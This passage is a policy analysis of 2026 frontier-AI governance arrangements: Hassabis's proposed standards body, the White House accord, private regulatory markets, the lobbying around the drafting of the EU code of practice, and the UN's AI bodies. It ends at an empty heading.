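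### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis gave the details of his plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July. He had already briefed the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other AI companies, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). His model is FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator.

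Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need to pay for first-rate engineers and a great deal of computing. Hassabis told Axios that independent members would hold a majority on the board, and he mentioned winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. He also wanted seats for industry, government and open-source developers.

The body would choose the benchmarks that determine whether a model is "frontier-class" and write the tests for such models, covering dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deception. It would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on anything relevant to national security. At first it would consult the leading developers on the tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. This sequence addresses the staffing problem, but it also lets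 the developers help write the tests while the body is still establishing how it works and what counts as dangerous.

Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, wherever the model came from and whether it was open or closed. In a serious emergency, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Models below the frontier would be exempt, which partly answers the complaint that heavy testing protects large companies from start-ups. A start-up would face the full testing requirements only on reaching the frontier, although that is also when it would start to threaten the companies on the board.

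Hassabis leaves open who would appoint the board, who would decide that the voluntary stage had succeeded, and who would hear an appeal from a developer whose model failed. Congress settled such questions for FINRA. Federal law requires most brokers to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and reviews its penalties. A private AI body could not ban a model on its own authority, so the compulsory stage would need a statute or some other government order. Until then, the body would rely on AI companies for its income and for access to the models it tested.

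The plan only partly meets Wheeler's conditions. Government would have a seat on the board and could eventually enforce the tests. Civil society would have no seat unless open-source developers count as civil society. Hassabis describes the approach as technically focused, so it contains none of the rules on competition and access that Wheeler thought most important.

Altman called the plan "thoughtful" and Musk thought it was a good basis for discussion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). But the companies disagreed on who should be able to stop a release. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block unsafe models. OpenAI's June proposal left that decision to the developer.

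In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a body that grew out of Hassabis's idea (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies had originally wanted federal oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026), but they were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

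### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed a single page with the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the page at length. Each company promised to:

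1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to fix any problems;
3. engage an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
4. designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the work, receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes what the auditors find.

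The auditor assesses only whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer with weak controls that work as designed could therefore pass. The signatories did not agree on a level of danger at which a company must hold back a model, or on a common method of testing. They also did not provide for a government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The accord has no process for validating AI auditors either. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, compares the promise with new California laws that create one.

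The reports go to a committee of the company's own board. How independent its members can be depends on who elects them. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who object.

The accord is voluntary, and the signatories wrote only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. Trump called it morally binding. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that it may still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that breaks a public promise. American law does forbid companies to deceive their customers, but to win such a case the FTC would have to prove that a company lacked "robust" controls, and nobody has defined "robust". The FTC also couldn't use this power against a company that made a modest promise and kept it.

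Cato, a libertarian think tank, also likes that the accord lets companies choose auditors without a government licence, since rigid licensing can slow innovation. It still wants clarity on when the government may intervene and with what tools.

Crowell & Moring point out that the companies' regular meetings to set standards also carry a legal risk. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Competitors who agree to delay products usually harm consumers, though in this case the delay might protect the public. If a public regulator ordered the same delay, it would largely remove the antitrust problem, so the companies have a practical reason to want government involved.

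### What followed the signing

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including the chairman of the FTC. According to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. He does know FINRA's system, because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, in Trump's first term. Huang, who signed the accord, still advises the president on AI.

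The force held its first meeting in mid-October and asked the president's scientific advisers to examine cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported that Clayton told CNBC the force had laid down "a protocol and path" for making sure that the companies implement the accord. He did not name a penalty for companies that fail to implement it. The force has 120 days, or until early February 2027 if counted from the announcement, to recommend what role the federal government should have in regulating AI. Congress is meanwhile considering the FRONTIER Act, which would write into law similar duties on risk management, governance and outside evaluation.

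Company heads and governments have since signed or endorsed other texts, including the Paris Call, which Google and Meta did not join. In December King Charles launched AI principles at Buckingham Palace in front of executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. The industry backed these principles, but their drafters did not intend them to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

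### Competing private regulators

The idea that a private body could regulate AI on the government's behalf predates these agreements. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislators lack the knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while industry self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to voters. Under their proposal, government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or better methods, and government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that fell short.

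Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government would authorise and oversee private certifiers, and a developer that opted in would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of the model. He argues, in part, that a single central regulator is itself open to capture by an industry or a political faction, which would leave nobody else to do its job. With several licensed bodies, government can close a bad one and let the others take over its clients.

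| | Hassabis's plan | White House accord | Regulatory markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | One standards body | An auditor of the company's choice | A licensed regulator of the company's choice |
| Who sets the standard | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The companies | Government sets outcomes; private regulators set methods |
| What happens after a failure | Nothing compulsory at first; later, no US release | The company's board committee sees to a remedy | Government can punish the company or withdraw the regulator's licence |

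Competition also creates a danger, because developers can move to the most lenient regulator. Suppose a private regulator earns equal fees from n developers, and one threatens to leave unless its model passes. Refusing would cost the regulator 1/n of its income. If it gives in, it would lose all its income if government found out and withdrew its licence, which happens with probability p. On income alone, the regulator does better to refuse only when p is greater than 1/n. The chance of discovery therefore has to be above 2% if the regulator has 50 clients, but above a third if it has three. Few companies build frontier models, so a private regulator in this field would need unusually close supervision. The officials supervising it would need much of the expertise that government turned to private regulators for because it lacked it.

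*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed how factories' pollution auditors were chosen and paid. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories then cut their pollution. Smoke is much easier to measure than a model's capacity for deception, so the result may not carry over in full. It still counts against the feature of the accord that Cato praised, and it suggests that the six companies could cheaply improve the arrangement by paying into one fund and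 letting somebody else assign the auditors.

California has come closest to putting the theory into law. It enacted SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, followed Ball's approach. The state attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, developers could choose whether to apply, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself against claims for injury or damage. Under the 2025 version of AB 1405, auditors would enrol with a state agency, and members of the public could report auditors' misconduct to it. Bills often change before a governor signs them, so these versions are a better guide to the design than to current law.

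Under that design, a public official could withdraw a private body's authority, which nobody can do to an auditor under the accord. But developers would still choose their certifier, and a voluntary scheme has to offer them something in return for joining. SB 813's inducement would make it harder for people injured by a certified model to win compensation. The public would benefit if certification prevented more harm than the weaker threat of lawsuits allowed. The two companies' support doesn't show whether it would, because they would have reason to back the scheme even if it only made them harder to sue.

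### Acting without the builders

All these designs give developers some influence over their evaluators, whether by funding them, choosing them or helping to write their tests. Independent directors and licences reduce the conflict of interest, but an evaluator who needs the developers' money and cooperation still has reason to avoid antagonising them. Defenders reply that governments have no alternative. Exame reported Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations as arguing that leaders cannot make credible promises about AI without the cooperation of the few executives who build it.

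The June order against Anthropic is the best available test of this reply. The Trump administration used its legal power over exports without the company's agreement. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, then restricted its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners vetted by the government. The American government evidently doesn't need the developers' consent to stop a release.

The administration's reasons for acting came partly from the industry. According to Exame, it acted after Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, and other sources suggested that Anthropic's models had flaws that could endanger national security. Anthropic considered this account exaggerated. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its own AI models, so Jassy was not a neutral source. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' return with officials who, according to Axios, had no established rules or protocol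 to follow.

Washington therefore depends on the developers mainly for information, and its own testers could supply more of it. CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June gives the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies. The order lets developers volunteer up to 30 days of early access, and Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether that access will feed into CAISI's work. The other governments at the lunch have less power over the developers. They can keep an American model out of their own markets, but they can't compel its developer to release it to them or to submit it for testing before its American launch, so for them Brandt's argument holds almost as she stated it.

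## The EU code of practice: firms helping to draft the rules that bind them

The European Union can keep an American model out of its market, and its AI Act sets the legal conditions for entry. The Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whether or not the company agrees. Its wording is vague, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, had a group of independent experts spell out the details and invited the companies to help.

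### A voluntary code under a binding law

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the few most advanced models, which the Act treats as carrying "systemic risk", roughly the potential for their advanced capabilities to cause very large-scale harm. These providers must assess and mitigate that risk, but the Act doesn't specify how, as the AI Safety Newsletter's *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* points out.

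The code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies the missing instructions. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for developers of the most advanced models. The code contains 40 measures, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). Providers may demonstrate compliance by signing the code and showing that they follow it, or by other means. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) describes the code as an aid to compliance while outside bodies develop technical standards.

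The drafters also inherited political questions that the Act had left unsettled. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory wrote with LobbyControl, traces the code to a 36-hour negotiation over the Act in December 2023. By its account, the negotiators weakened most of the binding duties on general-purpose models and left safeguards for fundamental rights and copyright to a voluntary code.

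### How the experts wrote it

The AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Bengio led the group on technical measures against risk. The experts wrote the text and took comments from everyone else. The main dates come from the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page of March 2025, and from later notices:

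| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Online opening session for nearly 1,000 people |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for model providers |
| November 2024 | First draft, then working groups and a plenary from 18 to 22 November |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| January 2025 | Working groups, provider workshops and a plenary |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| March 2025 | Working groups, a fourth round of provider workshops and a plenary; written comments close on 30 March |
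| 10 July 2025 | Final code |

The figure of 1,000 overstates how many separate interests took part. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gives it as a count of attendees, while the notice of the second draft describes them as "around 1000 stakeholders", including government representatives and observers. Corporate Europe Observatory puts the number of organisations at nearly 400.

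Providers attended the same plenaries as everyone else and also had their own workshops with the chairs. The workshops followed Chatham House rules, so participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The chairs based their questions partly on the providers' earlier written submissions. According to the Commission's notice in theinternetofthings.eu's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the experts based that draft on a public consultation and a workshop with providers. The companies therefore met separately with the drafters before there was a text to comment on, and outside influence is hardest to trace when it comes at that stage.

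The last stage was the least open. The Commission planned to finish by 2 May 2025 but took ten weeks longer, and the public saw no new draft in that time. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote in June that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. If so, they could comment on wording that nobody else outside the process had read.

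The experts could not put the code into effect themselves. The Commission could have approved it through an implementing act, a form of binding EU legislation. Instead, the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, confirmed that the code was an adequate voluntary way to show compliance.

### Discrimination leaves the mandatory list

The safety chapter lists the risks that every developer of an advanced model must assess. In the first draft, these included large-scale discrimination, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation and the use of AI to automate AI research. The second draft kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the mandatory risks but created a weaker category of additional risks for developers to consider.

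Google and Microsoft then asked for discrimination to be moved to the optional category. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers that the two companies had sent to EU member states, and found that both made the request in identical words. In the third draft, the experts moved discrimination to the optional category. A developer now had to examine it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

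The identical wording is good evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated, or copied from a common source such as a trade association, but it doesn't show that either persuaded the experts. Both conditions in the third draft resemble the Act's definition of systemic risk, which mentions both risks specific to high-impact capabilities and reasonably foreseeable harm. An expert who had never seen the lobbying papers could have reasoned that discrimination isn't specific to advanced models, because a crude hiring program can discriminate as badly as a frontier model. But the Act's definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, so it didn't require the experts to make the change.

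Suppose the probability that the experts would move discrimination off the list was 0.6 without effective lobbying and 0.9 with it. Their decision to move it would then multiply the odds that the lobbying worked by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, raising an initial probability of 50% to 60%. A much higher estimate would require knowing how many of the companies' other requests failed, or having notes from the meetings where the experts made the decision. The American government also pressed for a lighter code, and its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to it.

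The changes to copyright strengthen the suspicion somewhat. The code's experts had proposed "copyright due diligence" on datasets from third parties, but by the third draft developers only had to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright became a commitment to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. A representative of a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had fought the copyright measures much harder than those on external evaluation or risk mitigation. If the text softened most where the companies pushed hardest, that is stronger evidence of influence than a single match would be. Still, a campaign group selected these examples and published them before the code was final.

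That final version did not restore discrimination to the list of risks that every developer of an advanced model must assess. The four remaining risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when enforcement began, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights among the dangers that the most advanced developers must address. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group ARTICLE 19 had objected to the third draft because developers would judge which harms were foreseeable. They still make the first judgement under the final code, although the AI Office can now dispute it.

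### External evaluation survives, with exceptions

The duty to bring in outside evaluators fared better. The first draft called for independent experts to test the models with the most severe expected risks before release. By the third, developers needed an independent external assessment before putting any model with systemic risk on the market, unless the model qualified as sufficiently safe. The final code keeps a duty of external evaluation, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip the evaluation if the model is at least as safe, on the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if a proper search finds no qualified evaluator, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

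The wording also narrowed between the third draft in March and the final code in July. The draft called for outsiders to assess systemic risk, which could include the developer's safeguards and reasoning, while the final code calls for them to evaluate the model.

Much less is public about who wanted these changes. The non-profit representative reported that industry resisted external evaluation. But Corporate Europe Observatory, which published a company request matching the new wording on discrimination, published none matching the wording here. The exception for a failed search may also have an innocent explanation, since few organisations can test whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

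The code's requirement for outside evaluation suggests that the companies didn't get everything they wanted. Article 55 of the Act requires developers to evaluate their models and test them for weaknesses, but it doesn't expressly require anyone outside the company to do it. The experts added that requirement to the code and kept it through several drafts despite the resistance. A developer still chooses its own evaluator, as it does under the White House accord, but the code requires the evaluator to test the model and not just the company's controls.

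### The complaint about privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation, based on interviews with insiders and leaked lobbying papers, on 30 April 2025. They complained mainly about the provider workshops. The reported guest list included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops.

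Those organisations could attend working groups and plenaries, but they had to submit questions in advance through an online platform and vote on them. The AI Office normally took up the ten most popular, although some participants felt that it avoided the controversial ones. Nobody could unmute or use a chat. The head of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants to find allies, didn't receive it, and wrote down names from the screen instead. Her organisation called the procedure "flawed and AI-industry favoring". Civil society groups got one workshop of their own after the third draft, when, according to van der Geest, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

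Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring". He told Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. The Commission's own March 2025 page contradicts this second claim. There, the Commission describes the provider workshops as an addition to the companies' place in the plenary, and justifies them by saying that the code was mainly addressed to providers.

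That justification has some force, because a company that has to carry out a safety measure can explain whether it is practical. Google complained to the Commission that the process was unfair to model developers because other participants heavily outnumbered them. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not require civil society to be included at all. None of this explains why the companies' arguments had to be kept from the people who might have answered them. The AI Office had promised all plenary participants minutes of the workshops, but the campaigners' sources said the minutes never arrived.

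The two groups also objected to the contractors who supported the AI Office. Wavestone, a French consultancy, won a Microsoft partner award during the work. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. The third contractor, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had large technology companies among its paying members. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that in June the campaigners complained about the two consultancies to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration.

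According to insiders, the contractors prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Hundreds of organisations commented against short deadlines, so experts may have read some comments only in summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that ties to technology companies don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He thought it important to know whether the contractors had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked.

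The companies had a consultative role, because the independent experts kept control of the text. Repeated private meetings brought some companies close to drafting it, and closer still if they also saw the final version before anyone else.

### Who signed, and what refusal costs

The companies also had influence because the code would look feeble if they refused to sign it. Meta's chief lobbyist had threatened that the company would stay out unless the text changed significantly, and Google had cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters would therefore want to concede "enough to get them to sign". Under the Act, however, the Commission could have imposed common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by August 2025.

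Most of the large developers signed the code. The first list had some 26 companies, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The Commission had by then made clear that companies could opt out of individual chapters (MLex, *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*, 2025), so Meta rejected even a partial commitment. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025) and has to show by other means that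 it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the law, but it has to work out its own method of doing so and persuade the AI Office that the method is good enough. Under the Commission's guidelines, such companies can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code, so they know in advance what officials will look for. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

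### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $6 billion, or a tenth of its profit that year.

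Nobody has comparable powers under the White House accord. Meta signed the accord in September 2026, 14 months after refusing the code, and xAI signed all of the accord but only one of the code's three chapters. One would expect this if the companies were more reluctant to make promises that a regulator could enforce. But the accord, unlike the code, does not cover copyright, which may explain some of their reluctance to sign the code.

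The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to 24 August. One set concerned safety and security, including the independent external evaluations that companies had resisted during the drafting. The Commission did not name the recipients, although its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

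A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The Office does not appear to have fined a model provider by early December 2026, when Mätzler's analysis came out, so the size of the possible fines is still better evidence of the Commission's powers than of how it will use them.

Signatories have a continuing part in how the Commission applies the code. They set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and most of them have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. It is meant to promote a consistent reading of the code. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the fourth meeting, in July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about models in use could help monitor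 them after release. The agenda also covered systemic risk and web crawling for training data. Writers and publishers have a direct interest in web crawling, but membership is for companies that have signed the code.

The Commission's reading of the code matters because officials check signatories against the code first. In February 2026 the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into a possible gap between the code and the law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. A member of the European Parliament had complained that the Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy they use to develop a model, while the code excuses them in some circumstances. The code states that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. If the complaint is right, a signatory could follow the code fully and still break the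 law, and officials who checked it only against the code would not find out.

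## The United Nations bodies: every state represented, firms invited

All 193 member states of the United Nations can take part in its discussions on AI, and it invites companies too. The UN has no AI law comparable to the one EU member states used to give the European Commission the power to inspect a company's model.

Four UN bodies dealt with frontier AI in 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly conference that first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. A few days earlier, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) launched the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of politicians and company executives. The Security Council, which deals with war and peace, heard from AI executives on 23 September.

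| | Who may speak | Who decides | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Its 40 members, who may consult outside experts informally | The members | A yearly report that prescribes nothing |
| Global Dialogue | Governments, companies, civil society, researchers | Two co-chairs choose the topics and write the summary | A summary; in 2027, "common understandings" among governments |
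| AI for Good Global Commission | Heads of state, ministers, executives, heads of UN agencies | The commissioners | Calls to action |
| Security Council | 15 member states and the speakers they invite | The member states, five of which have a veto | Statements at a briefing; by a separate vote, decisions that bind states |

### Why none of them can bind a company

Companies are not members of the United Nations, so it can make rules only for states. General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations, but the Security Council can oblige every member state to act. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required states to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. In theory, the Council could likewise require states to license frontier AI. That would take nine of the 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States, and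 the decision would still bind OpenAI only through American law.

The Panel, the Dialogue and the Commission have no such power. The General Assembly confined the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters and wanted the Panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the Dialogue as a non-negotiating format, where participants exchange views and do not draft treaties. The Commission can't make rules either.

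Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy head, said in July that binding global rules are essentially unachievable in the current political climate. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that the remaining options, in Lamanauskas's view, are "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that reach users wherever they live. The EU's AI Act is one such framework.

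### The Scientific Panel

The General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue together in August 2025, without a vote. Its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets the rules for both. The Secretary-General recommends the Panel's 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. According to ITU, there were more than 2,600 candidates. Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace laureate, chair the Panel.

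Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution doesn't disqualify anyone for having such an interest, and it doesn't exclude people who work for AI companies. Because it allows up to two members per affiliation, five companies could in principle fill ten of the 40 places.

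Civil society groups had wanted stricter rules. CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* describes a proposal to bar anyone with industry backing from the Panel but still let the Panel consult companies. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), a response to an early draft of the resolution, called for strong safeguards against both corporate capture and domination by states.

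The main argument against a complete ban is that it would exclude much of the available expertise. Companies developed nearly 90% of the most notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% a year before, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*. The forum's proposal partly meets this objection, since the Panel could still question a company's engineers.

Disclosure also doesn't solve the Panel's larger problem of getting evidence. The Panel's task is to synthesise and analyse existing research, and it has no power to demand test results or access to a model. It can therefore assess only what companies and outside researchers have already published or choose to share. Stokel-Walker reports that, shortly before the Geneva meetings, the Panel warned that the evidence governments need may arrive too late for them to use.

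Funding is another possible tie to industry, since a company with nobody on the Panel may still help pay for it. Camelli and de Mooij note that the UN gave the Dialogue no new funds from its regular budget, and the Assembly told the UN secretariat to support both bodies within existing resources. The Assembly also encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, provided the amounts are public.

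### The Global Dialogue

The Geneva meeting drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*. If the 163 delegations had shared two six-hour days equally, each would have had less than four and a half minutes. With the other organisations included, each would have had less than 40 seconds.

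The people who choose the topics and write up the result have a lot of influence over a meeting this large. The president of the General Assembly gave both jobs to the co-chairs, ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. They held consultations on several continents before the meeting and published an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Protecting children was a recurring theme. The summary is the co-chairs' own text, so it doesn't commit any government.

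The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities. The co-chairs will take other participants' contributions into account, but only governments will decide what is agreed. Participants at a Geneva event complained that UN processes on AI don't show how outside contributions shape the outcome, according to the Global Network Initiative's write-up. Publishing a list of the proposals the co-chairs received, with the reasons for accepting or rejecting each, would partly address this complaint.

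Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of both the Dialogue and the Panel, told Stokel-Walker that technology companies call on governments to cooperate on AI safety but "have failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses it. The Dialogue is open to the largest AI companies, but they have little reason to come, because it can't bind them and their chief executives can meet the leaders who matter most to them elsewhere. On 24 September, for example, Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg dined at the White House with Trump and President Xi Jinping of China.

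### The AI for Good Global Commission

Executives sit on the AI for Good Global Commission. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, a software company that sells AI products. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who leads ITU, is vice-chair. Compare the Cloud's *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission* lists 44 founding members, including the presidents of Estonia and Iceland and the heads of Accenture, Qualcomm, Vodafone and FedEx. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also have people on the commission, but the American and Chinese governments do not.

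The Commission's organisers want to connect leaders who build AI, deploy it, make policy or represent communities, according to the launch announcement on IT-Online. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) describes the Commission as an attempt to bring executives and politicians together as AI regulation becomes more fragmented.

Commissioners meet once a year and issue "calls to action", which combine a short statement of priorities with specific projects. At their first meeting, on 8 July, they called for urgent action on aims that few people would object to: trust, fair access and practical uses of AI (ITU, *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push*, 2026).

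The Commission's agenda is more contentious. The AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* includes in its work on trust "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" needed for responsible AI, which covers how strictly to regulate and who should do it. The Commission's founding document, its *Strategic Overview*, adds the question of how the concentration of computing and data affects AI's development. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, which have an obvious interest in the outcome, will therefore help to judge whether a few companies control too much computing.

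The companies' presence makes more sense for the Commission's work on access. In *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, Munga (2026) points out that Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, and hopes that the companies on the Commission will help finance more. She also notes that Africa has more policymakers on the Commission than any other region, including the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo. No African government is a member of the G7.

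Munga is more cautious about results. The new body follows the model of the Broadband Commission, which ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010. Over 15 years, the commission's members made more than 70 policy recommendations and started lasting projects, including one to connect schools to the internet. But they missed several of their more ambitious targets, and about a quarter of the world's people are still offline.

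### The open letter

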